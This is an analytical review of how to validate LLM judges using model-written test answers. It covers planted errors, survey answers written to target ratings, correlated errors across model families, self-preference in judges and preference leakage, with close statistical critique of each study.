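Even experts can disagree about how serious a known fault is. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one medical error into each answer, and a program checked that the model had declared every change it made. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, then assessed 117 of the errors, with two reviewers for each error. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69% of the errors.

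Adding more faults to an answer shows that it should rank lower, but still not what score it should get. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) applies fixed edits at two levels of severity, such as dropping a smaller or larger share of an answer's sentences. A small Qwen model preferred the original answer in 82% of its decisions in English and 66% in Swahili. This suggests that small models, at least, grade less reliably in some languages than in others, although the test used only ten original answers per language. KC notes that the edits do not cover subtler faults, such as fluent falsehoods.

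Edits can produce answers at a range of scores when the marking scheme sets a deduction for each fault, as it did for the olympiad proofs of Ospanov and colleagues. The photosynthesis rubric has no set deductions, so no particular number of unexplained terms lowers a 3 to a 2. Edits also start from good answers, so reaching the bottom of a scale takes many edits, and the result may not resemble a naturally bad answer. Edits are best for checking that a judge detects particular faults, alongside a separate test of how it scores answers across the whole scale.

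### Reading 15 to 20 items

Ballı proposes checking model-written test answers before calculating any results. For every combination of generator, language and prompt, the tester reads 15 to 20 answers in full and reports the average length, how many answers copy the good answer, and how many begin with a conversational opening or contain fewer than three words. If such degenerate answers make up 10% or more of the total, the tester fixes the fault or leaves that combination out.

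The number of answers to read comes from a standard formula. If a proportion p of the answers is faulty, the number needed to see at least one faulty answer with probability C is

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

To have a 99% chance of finding at least one faulty answer, the tester needs to read 7 answers if half are faulty, 13 if 30% are, 21 if 20% are and 44 if 10% are. Ballı chose a sample of 15 to 20 answers by assuming that 30% were faulty. That figure came from the demonstration with edited sentences, where it was set arbitrarily.

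The case provides no evidence for that number. Every false answer was broken, so reading one would probably have been enough. A reader could easily miss a rarer fault, because 20 sound answers in a row are still compatible with a fault rate of about 14%. Counting copies and fragments is more useful for enforcing the double-digit limit, since a program can do it for the whole set.

A single case proves that a broken test set can go undetected despite a larger sample, a narrow confidence interval, a plausible mechanism and a change of generator. It cannot show how often this happens, and Ballı does not claim to know. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an account of a talk by Marius Buleandra of Anthropic, gives a second example. A new model appeared to beat its predecessor by nine points at data analysis. Buleandra read the transcripts and found that the new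 model habitually limited the size of its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. People are more likely to report cases where reading the raw text uncovered something than cases where it didn't, so we can't infer much about the typical benefit from two examples. But reading 20 short answers is a small effort compared with the harm of publishing a false result.

In a set written to target scores, each score should count as a separate combination, because a generator may write good answers for a target of 5 and unusable ones for a target of 1. With five scores, that means reading 75 to 100 answers for each generator and prompt. This should reveal answers that are cut off, copied or off the task. To establish what scores the remaining answers deserve, people still need to mark them without seeing the targets, as Bexte and Zesch's annotators did.

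## Survey answers written to a target rating and rated by the same model

Some market researchers and social scientists now use language models to imitate survey respondents. The model plays a person of a given age and income, writes a sentence or two about a product, and often converts its own words into a rating from 1 to 5. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, compares this self-rating to students grading their own exams and tests experimentally what difference it makes.

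In the experiment, a Claude model wrote survey answers to match target ratings, and three raters tried to infer the targets from the answers. The ratings measure the customer's opinion rather than the quality of the writing, so a 5 means a delighted customer. The risk of circularity is the same as with quality scores.

### Why writing and scoring should be separate measurements

Psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, treats giving an answer and scoring it as separate operations. A score is informative about an answer because the scorer could have disagreed with the writer. If the same process writes and scores the answer, agreement between the two steps may show only that the process is consistent.

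Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that a model's verdict on model-written text is circular however accurate the model is. In their scheme, a claim has warrant when accepted rules of inference connect it to observations, and a further step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new, independently validated rule. They count sensor readings as observations, but treat a language model's output as another claim. So when one model approves another's claim and the software records the approval as evidence, the claim is treated as better supported although nobody has observed anything new. They conclude that neither a stronger model nor better calibration can fix this, but they limit the result to systems that treat model output and observations alike.

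The argument is strongest when applied to judge validation. Suppose a judge's scores match the generator's targets on every answer. This would happen if both models were perfect, but also if both applied the same wrong standard for a score of 2. Collecting more answers doesn't help, because both cases would produce the same data at any sample size. Using a stronger judge doesn't help either, because the tester can only know it is stronger by comparing it with something other than models.

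This seems right about what agreement between models can establish. The claim that calibration can't help is less convincing. Sensors also make errors, and engineers trust them because they have calibrated them. Similarly, if people have checked a judge on a sample of similar answers, its score for the next such answer is evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude this by definition, since their validated rules are things like mathematical derivations and verified algorithms.

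The calibration still has to involve people. The score an answer deserves depends on people's agreement, so a person's score is a noisy observation of it, while a model's score is only a prediction. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) takes the milder position that agreement between a judge and a related model does not automatically count as independent verification, so how much it counts depends on how often the models make the same mistakes.

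### A rater that compares meanings

To measure the effect of self-rating, Vera Pichardo needed a rater that works differently from a chat model. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had introduced one in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. It uses an embedding model, like the SBERT model that Bexte and Zesch used to compare science answers by meaning.

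The tester writes one reference statement for each rating. In Vera Pichardo's version, the statement for a satisfaction rating of 3 begins "It was okay. Nothing special, not bad but not good either." The program measures how similar the answer is to each of the five statements and stretches the five similarities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then turns each stretched similarity uᵢ into a weight:

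wᵢ = exp(uᵢ / 0.15) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / 0.15)

The rating is the weighted average of the numbers 1 to 5, rounded to a whole number. For an answer beginning "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need", the raw similarities ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90. After stretching, the statement for 3 had a similarity of 1.00, and the next closest, the statement for 1, had 0.31. The formula then gives the 3 about 97% of the weight, so the rating is 3. The statement for 1 was closer to the answer than those for 2 and 4, so similarity of wording does not follow the order of the scale very closely.

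Maier and colleagues tested the similarity method against 9,300 real responses to 57 surveys about personal care products. With GPT-4o as the imitation customer, the method reproduced the spread of human ratings better than a second copy of GPT-4o that read and rated the answers (0.88 compared with 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match), and it was slightly better at ranking the products.

Vera Pichardo considers this consistent with a bias in self-rating. But Maier and colleagues didn't try a rater from another family, so their results don't show whether it mattered that the same model wrote and rated the answers. Their method also returns a spread of probabilities, while the model returns a single number, and this difference may explain some of the better fit. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the two methods ranked products about equally well by how likely people were to buy them, and self-rating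 did better on questions about product relevance.

### 345 answers and three raters

Vera Pichardo started with 69 survey questions, each paired with a human-written answer and a rating from 1 to 5. The questions covered eight subjects, such as satisfaction, trust and value for money, and the ratings were spread fairly evenly. For each question, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote five new answers aimed at the same rating, for a total of 345. Each of the five was in the style of a different imaginary person, such as someone blunt or someone who hedges. Claude's instructions included the ordinary labels of the scale but not the reference statements, because answers that copied phrases from those statements would have made the similarity method look better than it is.

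Claude then rated all the answers in a separate request. So did the similarity method, using an embedding model from the company Voyage AI. Vera Pichardo had registered the hypotheses and tests in advance, and added GPT-4o as a third rater afterwards. An error here is the rating minus the target:

| Rater | Matched the target | Within one point | Average error | Error variance | Matched on the human-written answers |
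|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73% | 100% | −0.23 | 0.21 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 100% | −0.15 | 0.23 | 83% |
| Similarity method | 50% | 90% | +0.08 | 0.87 | 65% |

The similarity method's errors varied four times as much as Claude's. Vera Pichardo had expected such a difference and calls it "variance compression", meaning that the model's ratings look more precise than they are. Because GPT-4o's errors varied as little as Claude's, Vera Pichardo concludes that the compression is a general property of language model ratings, not a result of a model rating its own text.

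### What the low error variance means

A more accurate rater also has a lower error variance, and a perfect one has a variance of zero. In this experiment, accuracy fully explains the variances, which can be calculated from the match rates and average errors. Neither language model missed by more than one point, so every error was −1, 0 or 1, and the variance of such errors is the share of misses minus the square of the average error. This gives 0.27 − 0.23² = 0.22 for Claude and 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.23 for GPT-4o, which match the reported variances apart from rounding. A rater that compressed the scale by giving every answer a 3 would have an error variance of about 2 on an even spread of targets.

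A sounder reason for the warning is that random errors average out over many respondents, while a consistent bias does not. Because the similarity method is less biased than Claude, its average should be closer to the truth once a survey has more than about 14 answers, provided the targets are right and the errors on different answers are unrelated. But someone validating a judge usually cares about individual scores, and the language models were clearly better at those.

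Claude's average error was close to zero at the ends of the scale, but it underrated answers with a target of 2 by an average of 0.66 points. Since it was never off by more than a point, it must have rated at least two thirds of those answers as a 1. If the answers were spread evenly across the five targets, those with a target of 2 account for more than half of the overall bias.

Vera Pichardo suggests that Claude wrote with some randomness, which made its language vivid, and rated with none, which made it cautious. Nobody has tested this, and it fits only part of the pattern. Vivid language should make a 2 read more like a 1, but it should also make a 4 read more like a 5, and Claude rated only about 2% of the answers above their targets. Perhaps Claude wrote a very dissatisfied customer when asked for a somewhat dissatisfied one. It may also rate slightly harshly, because eight of its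 nine errors on the human-written answers were also too low.

### Missed targets or a shared misreading

Claude and GPT-4o gave the same rating to 296 of the 345 answers, or 86%. If their errors had been independent, both would have given the target rating on about 0.73 × 0.75 = 55% of the answers and both would have given a wrong one on about 0.27 × 0.25 = 7%. Even if they had always given the same wrong rating in those cases, they would have agreed on only 62% of the answers.

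Some answers were harder than others, which raises agreement even if the models have no deeper connection. The answers aimed at a 2 were the obvious hard group. If they were as hard for GPT-4o as for Claude, expected agreement rises to about 69%, still far below 86%.

The reported figures imply that the two models gave the same off-target rating to about 65 answers, or 70% of those Claude rated off target. Claude may have written answers that missed their targets, which both models then rated correctly. In that case, the models are better raters than the table suggests, and the targets are unfit to serve as correct scores. Alternatively, the answers may have been on target and both models misread them in the same way. The targets would then be sound, but the models would share a fault that comparing their ratings cannot reveal. Both probably happened, so how far the targets and the ratings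 can be trusted depends on the proportions.

The comparison with the human-written answers weakly suggests that some of Claude's answers missed their target ratings. Both models misrated the same 4 of the 69 human-written answers (6%), compared with about 19% of Claude's. The correlation between their errors works out at about 0.28 on the human-written answers and 0.63 on Claude's. Missed targets would cause a rise like this, because every rater who read such an answer correctly would be marked wrong. All three raters also did worse on Claude's answers. If each read them as well as the human-written ones, between 10% and 23% of Claude's answers missed their targets. But the two models shared only four errors on the human-written answers, and neither Claude's accuracy nor the similarity method's dropped significantly in the registered tests.

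Another comparison is weak evidence for the opposite conclusion. On the 40 answers about intention to buy, the similarity method matched 70% of the targets and Claude matched 57%. If Claude missed only because the answers didn't express their target ratings, the similarity method should have missed those answers too, except where its own errors happened to match the target. Claude therefore probably misread some of the answers, although the difference is only about five answers.

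Human ratings of the 345 answers would settle the matter, but the experiment has none. A single researcher rated even the 69 human-written answers, and thought that a second person might reasonably have rated about 14 of them differently. Vera Pichardo calls this the study's most important limitation.

### Models from different families make the same mistakes

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models from different companies often make the same errors on questions for which people have supplied the correct answers, which would make a shared misreading plausible.

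*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But accurate models shared more errors than weak ones. Agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and 5 or 6 points higher when one of the two models was more accurate by one standard deviation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by a separate team, also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

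Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for judges, with better correct answers than most studies have. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people each had labelled. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

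effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one pair. Ten human labels per pair were worth about 5.8 votes by the same formula.

Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same model family (about 0.44) than between judges from different families (0.39). The three most similar pairs all crossed families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.59. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, fewer than before. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike.

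Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge counted as "wrong" had sometimes sided with a large minority of people. Ambiguity isn't the main explanation, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

The 0.59 is close to the 0.63 between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o on the survey answers. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it shows that two models from these families can share errors about this much when the correct answers come from people. A shared misreading could therefore explain most of the agreement on the survey answers, even if every target was right.

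Newer models seem to share at least as many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs from RewardBench. The three judges averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open models averaged 66% accuracy, and their errors correlated at 0.20.

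Wrong labels in the test could produce a similar result. Suppose 5% of the labels were wrong and each strong judge truly erred on another 3.3% of the pairs, independently of the others. Each judge would appear 92% accurate, their errors would appear to correlate at 0.56, and two of them would appear to err together about 7.5 times as often as expected by chance. Hossain and colleagues checked for this by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, which hardly changed the correlation. But they ran the check on open models that were wrong more than a third of the time, so a few bad labels made little difference. When judges are nearly always right, bad labels make up a large share of their apparent errors.

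The concern is realistic because Hossain and colleagues drew their pairs from the second version of RewardBench. Kohli chose the first version on the grounds that language models had supplied some of the correct answers in the second. But wrong labels probably don't explain everything. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the strong judges' errors should have correlated with the open models' errors at about 0.10, and the reported correlation is 0.07.

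Kim and colleagues had a similar difficulty when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The differences between each model's ratings and a human rating correlated between models at about 0.65. But each difference includes the same human rater's error. If that error varied as much as each model's own error, the correlation would be 0.5 even if the models' errors were unrelated.

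### What a judge from another family can fix

The usual advice for avoiding circularity is to use a generator and a judge from different model families. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get AI search engines to cite them, lists this first among its recommendations, which also include checking each dimension of the judge's scores against a sample marked by people.

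Using a rater from a different model family removes errors peculiar to the first family, including any favouritism towards its own writing, but these were a small part of the problem in Vera Pichardo's experiment. Replacing Claude with GPT-4o as the rater raised the match rate by two percentage points and reduced the average underrating from 0.23 to 0.15. GPT-4o would also have been a less reliable check on Claude's ratings than their agreement rate suggested. The two agreed on 86% of the answers, but on more than a fifth of those their shared rating differed from the target. By Kohli's formula, two raters whose errors correlate at 0.63 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent raters.

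Using models from different families has helped in at least one case. *DoGMaTiQ* reports that using both Claude and Llama models, together with questions tied to specific source documents, helped its grading of reports withstand a test for circularity. Much of this benefit may have come from the documents, because they give both models an outside source to check against.

A tester can get more independence by choosing a judge that differs in ability, but this helps less if the judge is often wrong. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, strong and weak judges' errors were almost unrelated, and adding five open models to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

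The similarity method has the same trade-off. Vera Pichardo proposes having a language model rate the answers and sending an answer to a person when the similarity method's rating differs by more than one point. This might catch large errors, but it would usually miss the most common problem in the experiment, answers written to earn a 2 that the models rated 1, because a similarity rating of 2 would be only one point away. The similarity method is also not fully independent of the language model, since embedding models and chat models are trained on much of the same text.

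*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) tests whether a written profile of a person's habits of thought helps a model predict how that person would react to events. A panel of five language models scores the predictions. To check the result, Gulaya repeated part of the study with two other models writing the predictions, one of them from another company, and also tried a larger panel of judges. The profile helped in seven of nine combinations of person and model. But Gulaya concedes that every writer and every judge was a language model, and that none of these checks can replace validation by people.

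The study's rubric assigns the lowest score, 1, to a response that declines to make a prediction, but all five judges sometimes scored such responses higher. The judges came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, so comparing one company's judges with the other's would not have exposed this shared fault. Gulaya found it by reading the responses alongside their scores.

The missing check on the survey answers would take little work, because Vera Pichardo has published all 345 texts with their targets and ratings. Several people could rate the 65 or so answers on which Claude and GPT-4o agreed with each other but not with the target, mixed with other answers so that the raters couldn't tell which were in dispute. The share of the 65 on which people sided with the models would have a standard error of at most about six percentage points. That is precise enough to show whether the answers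 missed their targets more often than the models misread them.

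## Answers with planted errors, written by one model and judged by seven

A tester can avoid scores by pairing a correct answer with a flawed one and asking the judge which is better. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a test, JudgeReva-Standard, and ran it on seven judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote and checked the flawed answers and was also one of the judges. Li and colleagues had a Claude model rewrite some of the flaws, so we can check whether judges from the generator's own family have an advantage.

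### How GPT-4o planted the errors

The 2,092 questions come from public collections in medicine, law, science, logic, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and so do the correct answers. For the 1,196 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o expanded the correct option into an explanation of three to five sentences. The other 896 kept the collection's own answer. GPT-4o then wrote a flawed answer to each question, with one of four errors in equal numbers:

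| Planted error | What GPT-4o had to do |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Add one plausible but unsupported claim |
| Reversal | Flip one logical relationship, such as cause and effect |
| Overclaim | Turn a qualified statement into an absolute one |
| Omission | Leave out one essential condition, such as a contraindication |

In a separate request, GPT-4o rated how subtle each flaw was from 1 to 5, where a 5 takes an expert to spot. It rewrote any flaw rated below 4, up to three times. The mean rating of the finished items was 3.82, because 431 of them never reached 4 and stayed in the test with a warning label.

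The required 4 is a target score, and the model that enforced it also wrote the flaws. The ratings were a poor guide to difficulty. Their rank correlation with the seven judges' performance was only −0.115, though the ratings probably bunched at 4, which would weaken any correlation. The check may even have passed some items whose flaw does no real harm to the answer, since such a flaw is also hard to spot. One researcher read the 431 labelled items and confirmed that each contained its intended error. The paper describes no such reading of the 1,661 items that passed, or of the correct answers that GPT-4o expanded.

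### Sixth of seven on its own test

Li and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o, which generated the test, had an advantage as a judge. It chose the correct answer 79% of the time and came sixth of seven, ahead of only GPT-4o-mini. It also scored below the average of the five judges from other companies on every kind of error except omissions. They conclude that the test doesn't systematically favour its generator.

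The ranking alone can't establish that, because it reflects both a judge's ability and any advantage it has. A weak judge with an advantage may still rank near the bottom, and GPT-4o is older than most of the other judges. To separate ability from advantage, we would need to know how it does on similar flaws that another model wrote.

Answer length also explains much of GPT-4o's low rank. Each item appears in three versions: plain, polished, and with the flawed answer padded to about twice its length. On the plain versions, GPT-4o was right about 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the five judges from other companies. Across all three versions, the figures were 79% and 90%. If GPT-4o did as well on the polished versions as on the plain ones, it was right on only about 55% of the padded ones. Some judges are known to favor long answers, and this bias has no clear connection with who wrote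 them.

Self-preference could not have helped GPT-4o much here. It wrote both answers to the multiple-choice questions, so a bias towards its own writing would favour neither. For the other 896 questions, where it wrote only the flawed answer, the same bias would have lowered its score. GPT-4o could therefore be strongly biased towards its own writing and still come sixth.

### The same questions with Claude's errors

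For a stronger test, Li and colleagues took 200 of the items, 50 for each kind of error, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new flawed answers. They kept the questions, correct answers, instructions and GPT-4o subtlety check the same. GPT-4o rated Claude's flaws about as subtle as its own, giving them a mean rating of 3.88.

Every judge did worse on Claude's flaws. The table gives the drop in percentage points for each kind of error, and for the share of items that the judge got right with the answers in both orders. The last column averages the five drops:

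| Judge | Fabrication | Reversal | Overclaim | Omission | Both orders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 13 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 14 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 | 13.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 22 | 17 | 12 | 32 | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37 | 24 | 26 | 5 | 30 | 24.4 |
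| Llama-3.3-70B | 40 | 22 | 12 | 16 | 34 | 24.8 |

The average drop is 17.8 points, although the subtlety ratings barely changed. A subtlety rating of 4 evidently means something different when another model writes the flaw, so a tester can't use the rating to make two generators' items equally hard.

The stronger judges lost fewer points on the harder items, whose flaws did not come from GPT-4o. OpenAI's judges lost 24.3 points on average on these items and Anthropic's lost only 12.9, which could suggest that OpenAI's judges have a large advantage on flaws written by an OpenAI model. But judges from neither family differ just as much. Google's two judges lost 12.7 points and Meta's Llama lost 24.8.

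Two pairs of judges were about equally accurate on the plain items of the full test, so their drops can be compared directly. GPT-4o and Llama, both at about 92%, had nearly identical drops. Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both at about 96%, and Haiku's drop was slightly larger, even though a Claude model had written the new flaws. Neither comparison shows a family advantage, but a small one is still possible. If one judge is right and the other wrong on 10% of GPT-4o's items and 25% of Claude's, the comparison has a standard error of about four points.

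The design also limits what the test can show about self-preference. Claude rewrote only the flawed answers, so a bias toward Claude's prose would tend to make a Claude judge pick the wrong answer. Skill at noticing Claude's kind of mistake could partly cancel that effect. To separate the two, each model would have to write correct answers as well as flawed ones.

It isn't clear why Claude's flaws were so much harder to detect. If the judges' starting accuracy was close to their accuracy on the full test, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama were right on only about 30% to 42% of Claude's fabrications. Guessing would give 50%, so something about the flawed answers led these judges to prefer them. Perhaps Claude invents more convincing details. Some of its flawed answers might also be no worse than the correct ones, in which case the labels would be wrong. Having people compare the 200 pairs without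 knowing the labels would help to decide between these explanations.

The order of the judges stayed mostly the same when the generator changed. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 1.00 for fabrications, 0.91 for reversals, 0.84 for overclaims and 0.93 for getting both orders right. It was only 0.25 for omissions, but the judges were within ten points of each other on those. These correlations are reassuring for someone choosing between judges that differ widely, but they provide little evidence about a family advantage of a few points. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet, for example, are 30 points apart on fabrications, so an advantage that small would not change their order.

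### Two ways to make the test harder

Most judges got more than 90% of the test right on most measures, so Li and colleagues made two harder subsets. The first contains the 245 items on which at least one of the seven judges chose wrongly, with the plain answers in their original order.

This selection is circular. The subset includes, by definition, every mistake that a judge made on those plain pairs, so each judge makes as many mistakes on the 245 items as on all 2,092, and its error rate is 8.5 times as high. This widens the gaps between the seven judges' error rates without adding any information about their order. An eighth judge would have an unfair advantage in the comparison, because its mistakes on the other 1,847 items wouldn't count.

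Researchers ran into a similar problem before AI judges became common. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined tests that software had filtered to remove items that were easy for a chosen model. In most cases the first round of filtering removed more than half of the items, so the choice of model largely determined which ones remained.

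To avoid selecting items by the judges' errors, Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to create the other subset. For about 288 items, it tried to add a small flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one, and it succeeded with 139. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again the best judge, at 76%, and GPT-4o was again sixth, at 60%.

This subset doesn't depend on the judges' errors, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the judges. Both Gemini judges scored below Claude Haiku on the full test, but one and two points above it on the items that Gemini had edited. A family advantage would produce this pattern, but with only 139 items it could easily be chance.

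The editing may also have changed which answer is better. On the 30 omission items, five of the seven judges (GPT-4o itself and the models from Anthropic and Google) picked the answer labeled correct only 33% to 38% of the time. Llama and GPT-4o-mini were close to 50%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that a judge's overall accuracy doesn't predict how well it notices omissions. But wrong labels would produce much the same pattern, because good judges would see that the edited "correct" answer had become the worse one, while weak judges would guess.

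### How far judges favour their own answers

Studies of self-preference provide more evidence about family advantage than JudgeReva-Standard does, but their figures depend heavily on how they adjust for answer quality. *Who Judges Matters* shows how a natural way of calculating the advantage goes wrong. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judged pairs of each other's answers, making 9,312 judgements in all. No model judged its own answers, so any answer from the judge's family came from a different model in that family.

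The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available wins, and the other three judges gave them 54%. This difference of 7.6 points measures the Qwen judge's bias better than the 16-point gap between its 62% for Qwen's answers and its 46% average for the other families' answers, because the outside judges also favored Qwen's answers. Comparing a judge's scores across families also makes Yi appear unbiased, because Yi's answers were weak. When its judge is compared with the outside judges on the same answers, Yi has the same 7.6-point bias as Qwen. Measured this way, the bias of the four families ranges from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and allowing for human preferences on a sample of the pairs hardly changed the result.

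Raw score gaps are no more reliable as evidence of self-preference in recent models. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' answers, Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for other differences between the answers.

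A judge may prefer its own wrong answer to a right one without being biased. A model that couldn't solve a problem often can't tell which solution is correct either, so it will sometimes pick its own by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, this comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

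The remaining bias varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Several smaller models showed no bias. So self-preference seems to be real but usually much smaller than early reports suggested.

Human scores allow a more direct correction. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of more than 5,000 answers from nine models and had the same nine models rate them. Leaving out an adjustment for what aspect of the answer was being rated, their model of a judge's score is

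judge's score = a + b × human score + c (if the judge wrote the answer) + d (if a relative wrote it) + error

Here a and b account for a judge that is generally harsh or compresses the scale, so c and d measure only the extra credit the judge gives to its own answers and its family's. Both c and d were positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and the small Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers.

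A precise rubric doesn't remove the bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 made few errors on other models' code, and 97% of its verdicts overall were right. When Pombal and colleagues compared code that was about equally hard to judge, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 wherever there was enough data.

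This may reflect a blind spot more than a preference for its own work. GPT-5 presumably made the same mistake when judging the code as it had when writing it. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points out of 100 more than a panel of other judges' scores would justify.

The usual precautions against self-preference have limited effect. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced it but did not eliminate it, and asking a judge to choose between two answers made it considerably worse than asking for a score. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, which studies medical answers, reports that hiding the models' names makes little difference, and that showing them reduced the bias by about 8%.

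### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the judge's own output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. They then compared these "students" in pairs, with each student's teacher as a judge.

Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds the average of its win rates under the two teachers. If one teacher gives its student 60% of the wins and the rival teacher gives the same student 40%, the excess is 10 points on an average of 50, or 20%. The score averages this over both students. These are the results for students built on Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B:

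| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

A high score means that each teacher gives its own student higher grades than the rival teacher does. People didn't rate these answers, so the score can't show which teacher is right.

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama are relevant to JudgeReva-Standard. They may mean that neither judge favours its own student over the other's, or that the two judges have similar preferences. If their preferences are similar, Llama is not a neutral comparison for GPT-4o, and both could have found GPT-4o's flaws easier to detect for the same reason.

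The effect weakens as the judge becomes less closely related to the teacher. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers, the score was 23.6% when the teachers were also the judges, 8.9% when closely related models judged, and 2.8% when older models from the same companies did. The effect also depends on how the student learns. Training on preferences between answers gave 5.2%, and only showing the student examples in its prompt gave −2.7%.

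Judges seem to favour their students' answers without recognising them. They identified their own students' answers no better than chance, although a small program trained for the purpose told the three students apart 82% of the time. The cue is probably style and layout. In a follow-up experiment with Gemini 2.0 as the judge, the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style. Neutralising the formatting had nearly the same effect.

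Testers have begun to check for leakage when they choose a judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI coach for dental hygiene, tests whether the Claude judge favours models that learned from Claude's output. It counts a difference as bias only if the difference goes in the expected direction relative to a control judge and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. When the study tests whether judges favour their own model families, the control is a Gemma model, unrelated to either of the two students being tested.

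### Which findings apply to answers written to a score

Nearly all of this evidence concerns answers that models wrote as well as they could. In score-targeted generation, most answers are bad on purpose, and none of these studies measured whether a judge overrates answers that its own model family wrote to score a 2. A deliberately bad answer may read less like the model's usual prose, which would weaken any preference for familiar text. *Who Judges Matters* suggests that familiarity matters, since answers from models in the judge's own family were about twice as predictable to the judge, word for word, as other answers.

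Pombal and colleagues found that judges overlooked failures in their own work. An answer that deserves a 5 has few failures to overlook, so a judge from the generator's family might score good answers about right and bad ones too generously. Unlike a constant bonus on every score, this would compress the scale and hide the weakness that a set with even score coverage is supposed to reveal. The effect may be smaller here, because planted failures are probably easier to notice than accidental ones.

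Preference leakage applies most directly when the judge was trained on the generator's output. Prometheus was trained on answers that GPT-4 wrote to target scores, and its grades then matched those scores more closely than GPT-4's own grades did. A developer who trains a judge this way would know about the connection, but a tester using a commercial judge usually can't find out whether its training data included the generator's output.

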